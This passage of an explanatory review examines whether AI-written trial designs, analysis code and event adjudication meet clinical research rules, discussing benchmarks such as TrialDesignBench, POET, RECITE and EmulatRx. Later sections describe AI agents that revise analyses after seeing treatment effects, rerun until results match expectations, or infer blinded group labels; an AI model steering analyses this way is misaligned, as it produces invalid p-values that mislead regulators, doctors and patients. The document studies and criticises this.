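# Whether AI-Generated Methods Meet the Standards of Medical Research

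## What clinical research asks of a method, and what AI now writes

Clinical research studies people to find out, for example, whether a drug prevents strokes, whether a scan finds a tumour early, or which patients in intensive care are likely to die. Doctors prescribe based on its results, so regulators, journals and ethics committees hold its methods to rules. Most of these rules were written with human statisticians and physicians in mind. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, are trained on broad data and not built for one medical task. They now do part of this work, including proposing trial designs, writing the programs that analyse the data, building tools that predict illness and carrying out whole studies of patient records. Some of the results look expert, but that is not enough to meet the rules, and AI can meet some of them more easily than others.

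### How a trial works

The standard test of a treatment is the randomised controlled trial. Investigators recruit patients with a disease and assign each one at random, in effect by coin toss, to the new treatment or to a control group, which gets a placebo, an established drug or sometimes no treatment. Random assignment tends to make the groups alike in age, severity and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment or to luck. Blinding keeps patients, doctors or the people analysing the data from knowing who got what, so that their hopes do not bias the results. The endpoint is the outcome the trial counts, such as death or a stroke. The protocol specifies how the trial will run, including whom it enrols, what they receive and what the staff measure. The statistical analysis plan specifies the analysis in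 more detail, and statisticians complete it before they learn who got which treatment.

The PARADISE-MI trial compared sacubitril/valsartan with ramipril in 5,661 people whose heart attack had left them with a weakly pumping heart or congested lungs. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a hazard ratio of 0.90, meaning that the rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke under sacubitril/valsartan was 0.90 times the rate under ramipril. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.77 to 1.05. That range includes 1, which means no difference, so luck alone could have produced the gap.

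Statisticians use a p-value to judge whether luck could explain a result. It is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. By convention, a trial succeeds when its p-value is below 5%. That threshold caps the rate of type I error, which is concluding that a treatment works when it does not. Power is the probability that the trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Designers usually aim for 80% or 90% power and reach it by enrolling more patients.

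*Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the phases of drug trials. Phase 1 tests what doses the body tolerates, in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks at side effects and early signs of efficacy in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 has to demonstrate a benefit in 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years, and phase 4 follows approval. About 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% past phase 2 and 25 to 30% past phase 3. Together, these rates mean that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get past phase 3, although all of them had looked promising enough to somebody to justify the expense.

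That record is the main reason clinical researchers want more than a plausible result. Suppose 100 drugs reach a large trial and ten of them work. With 80% power, eight of the ten will pass. About two of the 90 useless drugs will also pass, because the usual 5% threshold allows a 2.5% chance of a false benefit and a 2.5% chance of a false harm. So roughly one success in five is false, even if every trial is run perfectly. If each drug also had to pass a second independent trial, a useless drug would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both.

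### What the rules demand

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug must provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The statute, as quoted in a court opinion on the legal database Justia, defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by "experts qualified by scientific training and experience" to evaluate the drug. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, which the FDA last amended in 2002, lists the requirements for such a study. It needs clear objectives, a valid comparison with a control, reliable measures of how patients respond, and an analysis adequate to assess the drug's effect. Its patients must have the disease, and the method of assigning them to groups, ordinarily randomisation, must keep bias small. Comparison with past patients is acceptable only in special circumstances, such as a disease with high and predictable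 mortality, and an uncontrolled study cannot by itself support a claim of effectiveness.

Two provisions of the regulation bear directly on AI. A study must guard against bias from data analysts, as well as from patients and observers. If the protocol omits the proposed analysis, the study report should explain how the investigators selected their methods. The section doesn't specify who or what may write a method.

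For a long time, the statute was generally read as requiring two such trials. In 1997 Congress allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the notice of a revised draft guidance, now explains how companies working on any disease can use that option. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes this as a shift in focus from the old default of two trials to what had been the exception. If the draft becomes final, more will depend on the design and analysis of a single trial. Confirmatory evidence may still expose a mistake in that trial, but often there will be no second trial to do so.

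The common reference across countries is a set of guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). *ICH Looks to Global Expansion* (Brennan, 2016) recounts that regulators from the EU, the US and Japan began the ICH in 1990. It took its present legal form in 2015. Experts from regulators and industry draft the guidelines. The European Medicines Agency's page *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* explains that the member regulators then adopt them and must put them into practice, which in the EU is the job of the agency's committee for human medicines. The FDA publishes them as guidance for industry, which makes non-binding recommendations. The most important guidelines for the question of AI are E6, on the conduct and records of trials, and E9, on their statistics.

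These texts, along with additions from journals and methodologists, yield seven requirements. The design must be sound, meaning able to answer its question at an acceptable risk to patients. The hypothesis and analysis must be prespecified, meaning fixed before the outcome data can influence them. The statistics must be correct, and someone other than their author should have checked them. The results should be computationally reproducible, meaning that another team running the same analysis on the same data gets the same result. Records should let an inspector trace a number in the final report back to the patients behind it and see who changed what along the way. An AI model that supplies some of the evidence needs credibility, or justified trust in its performance, for its context of use, the specific job it does. Both terms come from FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial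 Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). A tool that predicts or diagnoses needs clinical validation, which means tests on patients at other sites and, ideally, evidence that using the tool improves care.

### What models now write

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed in *TrialDesignBench* that AI had made little progress in statistical design while it spread through the rest of the trial pipeline. They had five models recommend designs for 617 early-phase cancer trials, and none of the models matched the expert-validated reference. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) tests models on a related task, answering questions about how to design drug safety studies, and scores their answers against the protocols of real studies from European and US programmes.

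For analysis, AI usually writes code. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes training AI agents to choose and run hypothesis tests. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that plans, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues with little human input. These agents work in R, a programming language for statistics, partly because statisticians use it and can check each step against a reference analysis. Python's statistical packages often have different default settings, so a test with the same name can return a different number. *SurroPilot* (2026), from the same month, still described statistical inference as largely unexplored for language models in clinical research, with most existing systems used for protocol development, recruitment and paperwork. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, reviewed work up to May 2025 and considered models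 useful for protocols and statistical code as long as people validated the output. Both descriptions are probably becoming outdated quickly.

Language models also build prediction tools. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) concerns scores that doctors calculate at the bedside, where each risk factor adds points and the total indicates the risk of an event such as a stroke. CliMB, one of the systems that *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (2026) surveys, lets clinicians develop a prediction model by describing what they want in ordinary language.

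Some AI systems now also carry out complete studies. *ProCARE* (2026) automates research on real-world data, the records that hospitals and insurers collect during ordinary care. Its baselines include the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which receive a prompt and a path to the data and must return files and a report. *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026) also automates the whole study, but with only indirect access to the data. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) presents a system that also drafts the manuscript. Language models and human experts rated that system's research ideas well above those of commercial models across 171 cases. These ratings covered only the ideas, and a study based on a highly rated idea can still be wrong.

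### AI-written methods and AI models used in the study

An AI-written method is a design, analysis program or scoring rule produced by a model, which people can then freeze, read and test without running the model. This differs from using an AI model in the study itself, for example to read scans or decide whether a patient had a heart attack, because the model's outputs then become study data.

An analysis program and a model that reads charts need different checks. A 300-line analysis program does the same thing every time it runs in the same software, and a competent reader can work out what it does. A model that reads charts is closer to a laboratory instrument. Fixing its version helps, but nobody can read its billions of parameters and foresee how it will classify the next chart, so its readings have to be compared with a trusted standard on patients like those in the trial. FDA's 2025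 draft makes a similar distinction. It covers AI that produces information or data for regulatory decisions and leaves out uses such as drafting a submission, as long as they do not affect safety, drug quality or the reliability of results. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development*, a summary of an expert meeting in January 2026, ranks document drafting as low-risk and anything that directly affects endpoints or causal inference as high-risk. By that ranking, an analysis program is high-risk, even though writing it can feel like drafting.

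Suppose a trial's statisticians use a model to turn their existing analysis plan into R code. They read the code, run it on simulated data containing a known effect, and ask a colleague to write a second version independently. They lock the program when the two versions agree, and no one unblinds the data until then. The model's work is therefore finished before the first result exists. The model may well make mistakes that a human programmer would not, but they are in the code, where a checker can find them.

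In large trials, a committee of physicians reads the records of each suspected event and decides what it was. Marti-Castellote and colleagues gave this task to a system built on OpenAI's o1-mini. A second model assigned a confidence level to each ruling. Across all suspected events in the PARADISE-MI trial, the system agreed with the committee on 86% of deaths, 84% of strokes and 76% of heart attacks. Fewer than half of the 659 possible heart attacks received a high confidence level, and agreement on those was 89%. The estimated effect of the drug was nearly the same with the committee's rulings (0.90) as with the system's (0.91).

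That last figure is less reassuring than it looks. If a model errs equally often in both groups, missed events reduce the trial's power and false ones pull the ratio towards 1, but PARADISE-MI's ratio was already so close to 1 that false events could barely change it. The same problem applies to *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication* (Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues, 2026), which used the EUCLID trial, where the hazard ratio was 1.02 when people judged the events. GPT-4 identified only 76.3% of the endpoints that people had confirmed. Using its rulings gave a hazard ratio of 1.06 and a confidence interval some 15% wider on a logarithmic scale, which is about what losing a quarter of the events would do. A hybrid that sent the least certain 30% of cases to people identified 95.6%. Neither trial shows whether a clear benefit would still have appeared if AI had judged the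 events.

Newer models have replaced o1-mini and GPT-4 and presumably make fewer errors, but each would need its own comparison. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that successive versions of GPT-4 maintained their performance less well over time than a model built for the task. Investigators who rely on a hosted model could therefore unintentionally change their measuring instrument partway through a trial.

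Trials can also use model outputs more safely, to make the estimate of the treatment effect more precise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) used models to turn free text into numbers and to predict outcomes. Most of the gain in precision came from the text. Because treatment is assigned at random, a prediction based only on information from before treatment cannot systematically favour one group, so with a suitable analysis the worst a bad prediction can do is fail to improve the estimate. Randomisation does not give the same protection when a model wrongly decides whether a patient had a heart attack, because that error changes the recorded outcome.

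Finally, an agent may open the trial's data with the treatment groups visible, try several analyses and hand over a program for the one it judges best. Anyone can freeze the program, read it, rerun it and find no bug, so it counts as an AI-written method, and a check of the code alone would pass it. Its p-value is still invalid, because a p-value assumes that the choice of analysis did not depend on the outcomes, and here it may have. A human analyst who worked this way would break the same rule. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* also cites evidence that changing an agent's model or the persona in its prompt shifts the conclusions, even among analyses that pass a methodological audit. An inspector would also need to know what the agent could see when it made each choice, and what it tried and dropped.

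The regulation provides a fairly strong case that a method's origin does not matter if the method passes, since the characteristics it lists belong to the study and a correct program gives the same answer whoever wrote it. The statute's reference to qualified experts slightly favors the opposite view, though it can be read as requiring such people to run the investigation and judge the evidence, which they can do with code that somebody else wrote. The better reason to care about origin is that reviewers cannot test a program on every possible input, so they rely on long experience of where human colleagues make mistakes. If models make mistakes in other places, or produce methods faster than anyone can check them, passing review is weaker evidence that a method is sound than it used to be. How much weaker probably varies by requirement. Trial design is among the more demanding, because people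 have to judge a design before there are any data to test it on.

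## Trial design: whether AI-proposed designs are sound

Investigators can follow a protocol to the letter and still learn nothing useful because they measured the wrong outcome or enrolled too few patients. Most such faults can't be fixed once the trial is over, so the ICH guidelines put much of their emphasis on planning. Under E8(R1), the general guideline on clinical studies, revised in 2021, sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for trials) should identify in advance the features of a study that could harm patients or ruin the results if they went wrong, and protect those features. Under E9, sponsors should limit bias, mainly through randomisation and blinding, and enrol enough patients for a reliable answer. E9(R1), a 2019 addendum, adds that they should give an exact description, called the estimand, of the treatment effect the trial will estimate.

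A design is sound if it meets these demands for the question at hand, whether or not it resembles earlier trials. Resemblance is much easier to measure than soundness, because registries hold hundreds of thousands of past trials but none lists only the well-designed ones.

### The estimand

Suppose a company hopes that its heart failure drug keeps patients alive and out of hospital. The estimand for its trial has five attributes.

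| Attribute | In this trial |
|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug plus usual care, compared with placebo plus usual care |
| Population | Adults who left hospital within the past two weeks after treatment for heart failure |
| Variable (the endpoint) | Whether the patient dies or returns to hospital with heart failure within a year |
| Handling of intercurrent events | If a patient stops taking the drug, later deaths and admissions still count |
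| Population-level summary | The difference between the groups in the percentage of patients with an event |

Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and either change what the outcome means or make it impossible to observe. The most common is stopping the drug. This company uses a treatment-policy strategy, which counts what happens to patients even after they stop. It could instead use a hypothetical strategy and estimate what would have happened if everyone had kept taking the drug.

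The choice of strategy changes the size of the effect. Suppose 30% of placebo patients have an event, and the drug would cut this to 17.5% if everyone took it for the full year. If a fifth of the drug group stops almost at once and gets no benefit, their rate stays at 30%, and the rate for the whole group is 20% (80% of patients at 17.5%, 20% at 30%). The effect is 10 percentage points under the first strategy, which includes the patients who stopped, and 12.5 under the second, which estimates the effect if everyone had kept taking the drug. Both figures are correct, but a language model can easily write a fluent endpoint section without specifying a strategy, as human authors did for decades before the addendum.

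### How many patients

The estimand also affects how many patients the trial needs. For event rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximate number per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold and 0.84 from 80% power. With rates of 30% and 20%, about 291 patients per group suffice. A designer who plugged in 17.5% for the drug group would enrol only about 180. If the analysis then counted the patients who stopped, the trial would have about 60% power, and nothing in the arithmetic would look wrong.

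The bigger danger is the assumed 30% event rate without the drug, which usually comes from older trials and may be too high because care improves. If the true rates are 25% without the drug and 20% with it, the trial needs about 1,091 patients per group. That is nearly four times as many, because the difference is half as large and the sample size formula divides by its square. A trial with 291 per group would have only about 30% power. It would reach significance only if it observed a difference of at least roughly 6.8 points, so a significant result would exaggerate the true 5-point benefit. If the drug instead prevents a third of events whatever the starting rate, 25% falls to 16.7%, the trial needs about 369 patients per group, and 291 per group gives roughly 70% power. Which assumption is more plausible depends on how the drug works.

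Current models can do this arithmetic by running a few lines of code. Judging which rates to assume is harder, and a protocol looks no different when the guess is poor. Sponsors who follow E9 write down where each assumption came from and check how the sample size changes if the assumption is wrong. AI could make that check routine, since an agent can easily test fifty combinations of rates. Sponsors can also plan to revise the sample size partway through the trial, under rules they fix beforehand.

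Many teams have no statistician to do this. *International Stakeholder Guidance for Improving Informativeness of Randomized Clinical Trials* quotes an Irish investigator who estimated that the country has fewer than ten statisticians, perhaps closer to six, whose job is to support university-sponsored trials. These teams would gain the most from an AI statistician, but they are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

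### Dose-finding trials and the expert decision tree

In early cancer trials, investigators give a few patients a low dose, watch for dose-limiting toxicity (side effects severe enough to rule out a higher dose), and then choose the dose for the next patients. Under the old 3+3 rule, three patients receive a dose. If none has such a toxicity, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose. If two or more do, escalation stops. The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) instead compares the share of patients with toxicity at the current dose with two fixed limits, which are about 24% and 36% for a target toxicity rate of 30%. The dose goes up if the share is below the lower limit and comes down if it is above the upper limit.

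Both methods look for the maximum tolerated dose. That made sense for chemotherapy, where more drug usually kills more of the cancer. Many newer drugs reach their full effect at lower doses, and going higher mostly adds side effects. Project Optimus, an FDA initiative, therefore steers early trials towards the optimal biological dose, which investigators choose by weighing benefit and toxicity together. Most recorded trials, however well run, were designed to find the maximum tolerated dose, and Tang and colleagues conclude that they can no longer serve as correct answers for a model to learn from.

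Tang and colleagues built a decision tree of how experienced statisticians choose a design. Its branches depend, in order, on whether the trial is a dose-finding trial, whether it seeks the maximum tolerated or the optimal biological dose, whether it escalates one drug or a true combination, and whether toxicity appears late relative to the pace of enrolment. Each path ends in a class of acceptable designs. Statisticians reviewed the tree's recommendations for all 617 trials. The models tested were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5, o3, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Their inputs left out the design each trial had used, and a recommendation counted as correct if it fell in the right class.

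The models received five levels of input. The first contained only the protocol's background, rationale and objectives. The second added attributes such as the drugs, the definition of toxicity and the period over which doctors watch for it. The third added design factors, which experts infer because the documents do not state them. The fourth and fifth were the second and third with the decision tree added. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, weights every class equally, however rare.

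| Input | Average accuracy | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic context | 0.436 | 0.225 |
| Context and attributes | 0.614 | 0.307 |
| Context, attributes and design factors | 0.806 | 0.531 |
| Context, attributes and tree | 0.715 | 0.547 |
| Context, attributes, design factors and tree | 0.868 | 0.728 |

BOIN is the reference design for 366 trials and 3+3, which belongs to the same class, for 59. A program that always answered "BOIN" would have had an accuracy of 0.689, which is higher than the average model's at the first two levels and slightly below it at the fourth. With basic context alone, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.749 and Claude Opus 5 only 0.248. But Llama's balanced accuracy was just 0.219, so its lead probably came from favouring the common answer. With full context, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.955.

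Tang and colleagues trace the failures to two causes, the first being that models often fail to infer the design factors. For example, when a protocol does not say whether investigators must wait for the observation window to close before raising the dose, the decision tree divides the window by the interval between patients and picks a late-toxicity design if the result is four or more. If staff examine each patient every three weeks for nine weeks, and a new patient arrives every two weeks, the window is 63 days and the ratio is 4.5. A model that mistakes the three-week visit schedule for the window gets 1.5 and chooses the wrong class. Even when given the tree, the models differed from the reference on late toxicity in 26% of cases, and in 12% when they were also given the design factors.

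Models also had difficulty identifying combination designs, recognising only 20% to 45% of the true ones. Many trials add a new drug to a standard one given at a fixed dose, which leaves only one dose to find, but models sometimes treated these as searches over two doses. The distinction is hard for others too. The reference labels at first included 51 combination designs, and the experts who rechecked them moved 31 to the single-drug group.

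The second cause is disorderly reasoning. Having the models answer the tree's questions one by one raised balanced accuracy by 0.24 without any new facts about the trial, slightly more than the 0.22 they gained from the design factors. Some of the 0.24 gain must come from seeing the rules behind the reference answers, since the tree is also the marking scheme. The top score of 0.868 therefore mostly measures how well models follow an expert procedure when given the difficult facts.

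The benchmark is weakest on the change that motivated it, because its results give little indication of whether models would recommend seeking the optimal dose, as FDA now wants. The tree takes the aim from each trial's stated objective. It set aside 142 of the 617 trials as outside its scope, and of the 475 that received a design, 469 sought the maximum tolerated dose and only six the optimal biological dose. A model would have lost the point for advising a sponsor to seek the optimal dose instead of the maximum tolerated dose, but not for recommending 3+3 in place of BOIN.

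### Agreement with registered trials

An older and cruder test is to hide a real trial's design and check how closely a model reproduces it. *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design* (Jin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to GPT-4-Turbo-Preview, using 20 late-phase trials that dated from after the model's training data ended. Ten had results in leading journals and ten were only registered. The model matched 72% of the design elements, doing well on treatment arms (93%) and recruitment (88%) and badly on eligibility criteria (55%) and outcomes (53%). The model is long out of date, but the scoring method is still common.

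The scoring makes the high figures less impressive. The prompt already named the intervention, so part of the 93% came from repeating the prompt. "Recruitment" covered only age and sex. The eligibility score was the share of the model's criteria that matched a real one, so leaving out an essential exclusion did not lower it. The model did not have to produce a sample size. It did worst on outcomes, which are part of the estimand.

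Two clinicians (a pharmacist and an anaesthetist) also rated the designs from 1 to 3 on qualities such as safety and clinical accuracy. GPT-4's designs averaged above 2 on every quality, close to the original designs' scores. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that several designs can be acceptable for the same trial. That is surely true, but two raters using a three-point scale could also miss real differences.

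Comparing an AI-proposed design with a registered trial catches gross errors, such as the wrong comparator for a well-studied disease, but is otherwise a poor way to judge quality, because registered designs are often not very good. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) cites estimates that sponsors amend 76% of protocols at least once, at a median cost of $535,000 for each phase 3 amendment, and that only 31% of trials funded by the UK Medical Research Council met their original enrolment goals. A model that exactly reproduced the original protocols would also have reproduced their mistakes.

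Simulation avoids this problem for some designs. To test a dose-finding rule, a statistician assumes a set of true toxicity rates, simulates the trial thousands of times, and counts how often it ends at the right dose and how many simulated patients received too high a dose. The results depend on the assumed rates, but the statistician can vary those rates, and no past trial is needed. Tang and colleagues did not simulate the designs their models recommended.

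### Eligibility criteria

Researchers have worked most on eligibility criteria, probably because so much text is available. Overly strict criteria slow recruitment and limit the patients to whom the results apply, and they can also reduce a trial's power, according to *Data-driven trial design*. But loosening them can expose patients to harm, and it shrinks the average effect if the added patients benefit less. Any change to the criteria also alters the population in the estimand.

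Das, Kero and colleagues (2026), in *POET*, hid one criterion at a time from real trials and asked GPT-4.1 to supply it. A model then rated each guess from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the hidden criterion. The first guess averaged 0.54. When the prompt named the type of criterion, such as laboratory values, the average rose to 1.39. For rare criteria, which Das and colleagues say clinicians most often struggle to recall, the average was 0.50 even with the hint. The suggestions may still be useful as a reminder list. The score has the same weakness as Jin's as a measure of quality, because a better criterion than the one the sponsor chose would get a low mark.

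Ro and Abbasi-Asl set a more practical task, in which a system receives a trial's original criteria and a document that supports changing them, then writes the revised criteria and cites the passages behind each change. The researchers drew 11,913 cases from amendments to 5,735 registered trials and tested 15 model configurations on a sample of 3,116. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each result from 0 to 4 against the sponsor's actual revision, and agreed with ten human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The best configurations averaged about 3, meaning largely equivalent. Excluding trivial edits, 68% of GPT-4o's own revisions scored 3 or more, and 19% were fully equivalent.

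In these cases the sponsor had already decided what to change and had written the decision in the document, so the test measures whether a model can find instructions in a very long text and carry them out. That ability matters because a missed or garbled criterion can let the wrong patients into a trial, but the test doesn't measure whether the change was wise.

Ro and Abbasi-Asl looked for changes that no sponsor had yet decided on by having agents search the literature for recommendations and match them to registered trials. They found 44 matches, all in cancer. One paired a lung cancer trial with a paper recommending that trials admit patients with brain metastases, other cancers and weaker kidney function, which could double the number of eligible patients. But this trial already accepted the recommended level of kidney function. It excluded *active* brain metastases, so patients with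 controlled ones may have qualified already. The trial's listed estimate still rose from 43 patients to 86. Ro and Abbasi-Asl call such estimates directional and have not checked them against actual enrolment. The example suggests that a clinician needs to read the criteria closely to confirm even the direction.

### EmulatRx

EmulatRx, published by Weill Cornell Medicine researchers in *Nature Communications* in July 2026, goes further and tries out its designs on hospital records. It uses target trial emulation, which imitates a randomised trial with existing records. *TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version from the same group, with the same five agents. The Supervisor coordinates the work. The Trialist retrieves earlier trials of the same question and converts their criteria, treatments and outcomes into standard medical codes. The Informatician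 turns the codes into database queries that find matching patients. The Statistician compares treated and untreated patients, adjusting for differences between them because nobody assigned treatment at random. The Clinician checks the choices against the medical literature. If too few patients match, the Clinician may propose a looser criterion, and the agents repeat the process. A human expert can interrupt and correct the agents at any point.

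Li, Pan and colleagues tested the agents separately. With GPT-4o, the Trialist found 42 of the 43 medical concepts in the criteria of five trials. The Informatician made 12 errors in its queries for those trials, five of them in the trial with the most complex criteria. On invented data where the treatment had no effect, the Statistician estimated a hazard ratio of 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.20. This result is correct, but all four language models tested gave the same estimate to four decimal places. It therefore probably came from the statistical software that the agents share, and is weak evidence of how well any of the models chooses a method.

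The finished system reproduced many of the treatment effects reported in historical trials, according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*. In the earlier version, at least, the agents could see the expected answer. When the Statistician agent's result was surprising, the Clinician agent checked it against established knowledge and could propose adjustments. Repeating this until the result agreed with the literature would reproduce known effects, but it would be much less reliable for a new drug.

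Two other features of that version could lead to unsound designs. The first is that when the overall effect is not significant, the Statistician may split the patients into subgroups and look for one where the treatment works, stopping if several splits find nothing. A future trial in the chosen subgroup would still be valid, since it would enrol and randomise new patients. But the effect in a subgroup chosen for its large effect is usually an overestimate, and a sponsor who sized the trial on it would repeat the error of the heart failure example, which had 291 patients per group but needed 1,091. The second is that gaps in the records can shape the protocol. In one example, the agents find that many patients lack lactate measurements and agree to use base excess, another blood measure, instead. This is reasonable with old records, but the staff of a new trial could measure lactate.

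The approach depends on finding the right patients. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adapted EmulatRx to a synthetic hospital database with 1,024 tables and had it build patient groups for 24 protocols, twice each. EmulatRx's programs ran in 23 of the 48 attempts, and none of the 48 produced a fully correct set of patients and counts. Twenty of those 23 returned no patients, although some qualified. The test probably understates what EmulatRx can do in the setting it was built for, because the developers of a competing system, which got 44 of 48 right, did the adapting and ran the test. Still, empty results are a particular hazard for EmulatRx because it responds to small patient numbers by loosening criteria, so it could weaken a good criterion when the fault is in the query.

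### Trials on new patients

Nobody appears to have tested an EmulatRx design prospectively, by enrolling patients under it. The clearest source for this is a consultancy's blog post, Saram Consulting's *Five Agents, One Protocol, Zero Prospective Validation* (2026). It is not a strong source, but Weill Cornell Medicine's account is consistent with it. That account describes only tests on existing records and past trials, and according to it, the system needs broader validation before clinical or commercial use. Fei Wang, who led the work, said there that "we still need randomized controlled trials" and that the question is how to design them.

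Saram Consulting also argues that machine-readable protocols made such systems possible. In November 2025 the ICH adopted M11, a standard template for exchanging protocols electronically. M11 can't have been essential, because the earlier version of EmulatRx was public seven months before that. It should still help with checking, since a program can flag a missing estimand more easily in a structured file than in a 140-page PDF.

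AI has helped run real trials. An article in Clinical Leader, a trade publication, is about a study in which i-Cubed used AI to generate documents, engage patients and integrate data, among other tasks. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *An End-to-End Agentic AI Platform to Automate Clinical Trials* (2026) announced an October 2026 presentation by Christoph Hornik of Duke on a platform of AI agents for automating trials. Both are proofs of concept. A trial that runs smoothly under AI shows that the operations can work, but testing whether AI chooses better designs would require comparing its choices with those of statisticians working from the same brief.

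FDA has proposed a pilot programme on how AI could improve early-phase trials, which might provide such a comparison. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked the agency to explain its objectives, set specific metrics and goals, create a governance structure and consider aligning its approach with other regulators. The metrics are probably the most important of these requests, and good ones already exist for dose-finding trials. FDA could count how many patients received doses that proved too toxic or too weak to help, and check whether the chosen dose was still suitable in the next phase. Time saved on drafting would be easier to report, but it would be almost no evidence of whether the designs were sound.

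## Prespecification: fixing the analysis before seeing the data

A well-designed trial can still produce a false result if its investigators choose the analysis after seeing what each option gives. Even an excellent method can mislead if they chose it because it gave a p-value of 0.03. Prespecification prevents this by fixing the hypothesis and analysis before the outcome data can influence them. It doesn't guarantee a good analysis, since a crude method chosen in advance also meets the requirement.

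### How trials fix an analysis in advance

The earliest step is registration, in which the sponsor enters the trial in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov before the first patient enrols. The entry gives the trial's planned size and its primary outcome, the endpoint used to judge whether the trial succeeded. The registry keeps every dated version, so readers can check whether the published article reports the original primary outcome. Since 2005, the leading medical journals have required registration before enrolment as a condition of publication. But a registered outcome such as "death or readmission for heart failure within a year" could still be analysed in dozens of ways.

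The statistical analysis plan removes most of that freedom. It specifies which patients to include, which statistical model to use, which variables to adjust for and how to handle missing values. Under E9, statisticians may finish the plan after the last patient's last visit, as long as nobody has revealed which patients received which treatment. Until then, they may look at pooled data from both groups, because pooled data give almost no information about which group did better. They might notice, for instance, that a tenth of the blood samples are missing.

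The people who write the plan and the programs should not know which patients are in which group, so a colleague outside the team usually holds the group labels, or replaces them with random ones so that the programs can run. An AI agent is easier to blind than a statistician in one respect, because the team can control which files it receives. But if those files include heart rates, and the drug slows the heart, an agent that explores the data could infer which patients received the drug, even if no one intended it to.

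Transparency is a separate requirement from prespecification, though agents make the two easy to confuse. An agent can log every model it fits, every result and its reason for each next step, which few human analysts do. Suppose it logs 40 analyses of a trial and reports the most favourable one with the log attached. The analysis is transparent but not prespecified. Readers will rightly discount the result, but they can't calculate by how much, because that depends on what the agent would have tried if the early results had been different. Conversely, a plan that a company fixes in advance and never publishes meets the definition of prespecification, but outsiders can't confirm that it does.

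### The arithmetic of many tests

If a drug does nothing, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. An analyst who runs 20 independent tests has a much smaller chance of getting all 20 right, so the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. With 100 tests it is over 99%. Half of these false positives would make the drug look harmful, which is not a finding a sponsor would promote, but the chance of at least one false *benefit* in 20 tests is still about 40%.

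Statisticians can correct for this when they know how many tests there were. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.25%. The chance of any false positive then falls below 5%. But a trial with 80% power at the usual threshold has only about 41% at the stricter one. This loss of power is a large part of why most trials name a single primary outcome.

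Different analyses of the same outcome in the same patients tend to agree, so they inflate the false-positive rate less than independent tests do. If the test statistics of 20 analyses have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the chance of at least one false positive is about 15%, still three times the nominal 5%.

An analyst can also produce an invalid p-value with a single test if the data influenced the choice of test. Suppose an analyst notices that a drug seems to work better in men, tests the effect in men only, and reports one p-value. That p-value is invalid because, with different data, the analyst would have noticed something else and tested that. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths". The danger grows with analytic flexibility, the range of defensible analyses that the question and data allow.

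### Why agents break the rule by default

An agent reads the output of its code and then revises its work. This is a good way to write software, because the output shows whether the code works. In a trial analysis, the output is the treatment effect, so an agent that works this way breaks the rule that the analysis must be fixed before seeing the data.

An agent can bias an analysis without having a motive to. Careful analysts recheck their model after an implausible result, but anyone who rechecks only surprising results will end up with too many expected ones. An agent can repeat this cycle dozens of times in a few minutes.

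In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) measured how far this can go, using four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each question came with a real dataset, which for immigration was a survey of about 152,000 people.

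The agents ran on Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model. Each received a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the dispute, then an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. No agent was asked for a particular result. Each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, reading the results between rounds, then chose one of its 100 models to report. Twenty agents for each belief on each question produced 160 reports. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

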